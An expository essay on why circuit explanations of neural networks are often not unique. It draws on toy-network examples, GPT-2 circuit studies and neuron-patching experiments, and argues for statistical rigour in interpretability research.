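Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. An explanation of a network may not be identifiable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The network therefore always outputs X, and either node alone would be enough to produce that output.

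If we judge each candidate circuit by its faithfulness, setting any node outside the circuit to 0, then the circuits containing only A, only B, and both nodes all reproduce the output perfectly. Testing more inputs would not break the tie. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the one with both nodes, which is the complete description, and leaves the other two tied.

Intervening on a single node distinguishes the circuits. The table compares the network's output with the output that each circuit predicts. A circuit that omits a node predicts that changing that node has no effect.

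| Situation | Network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every row.

The example is easy because we know which nodes to set. Méloux and colleagues tried a related intervention on their XOR network, where they had already found 85 perfect circuits. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out each step. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from one input into a run on another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they had 159 different assignments of steps to neurons that passed. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations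 rose from 38 to 910,000, and the latter is an undercount because the search skipped the denser circuits.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models could behave differently. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found two circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2, a language model, that both gave the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance. Over 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

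This is strong evidence that a search doesn't return *the* circuit, but the two circuits are not independent routes like A and B. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 left 93% of the second one's edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. So either the second circuit depends on some of the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the network interferes with it. Part of the variety also comes from a weak criterion, since a circuit only had to rank one name above the other. When circuits from another search method had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap between them rose from 6% to 34%.

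Yavuz looked for alternatives within a chosen group of neurons, using two-step questions. In one, the first step gives Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the second gives the answer, Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made the models prefer "Simba". Across three models, patching all 12 neurons this way switched the answer in 28 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets in each case, and in 17 of the 28 found two subsets with no neuron in common that each switched the answer alone.

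Many of those 17 cases may have a simpler explanation than duplicate mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so any subset with a large enough combined effect would switch the answer. Consistent with this, 13 of the 15 cases in which the model was less confident in its original answer had such alternatives, compared with 4 of the 13 in which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Still, a paper that reported only the full group of 12 would wrongly suggest that all 12 are necessary.

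### Better methods and practical usefulness

Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in response that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. That is true of those examples, but some improvements come from better measurement. Gradients predicted the effects of ablations better than probes did because they measure something closer to those effects, and no significance test would have made the probes' predictions as good. Researchers who use a better measurement still need to correct for multiple testing. If they rank 32,768 latents by average gradient effect on a few dozen prompts, the top latent will rank first partly by chance.

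Others hold that an explanation only has to be useful. On this view, it doesn't matter that a network has 85 valid circuits if any one of them predicts what the network will do. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously and suggest that researchers state their practical goal, so that others can judge the explanation against it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings. If steering with a latent raises a benchmark score by two points, the researcher still needs to know how often a random direction of the same size would raise it as much, and how many latents she tried.

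Usefulness also depends on the task. In the two-pathway network, the circuit containing only A is good enough for predicting the output on ordinary inputs. But an engineer who removed A to switch the behaviour off would find that nothing had changed, because B still works. So a practical goal can require the complete explanation, and the engineer may not find this out until the intervention fails.

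A more radical response is that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use both without choosing between them. The comparison suits explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention. The circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B predict different results when someone sets A to 1, and an experiment can show that both are incomplete. When no available experiment can separate the candidates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of just the one the search returned.
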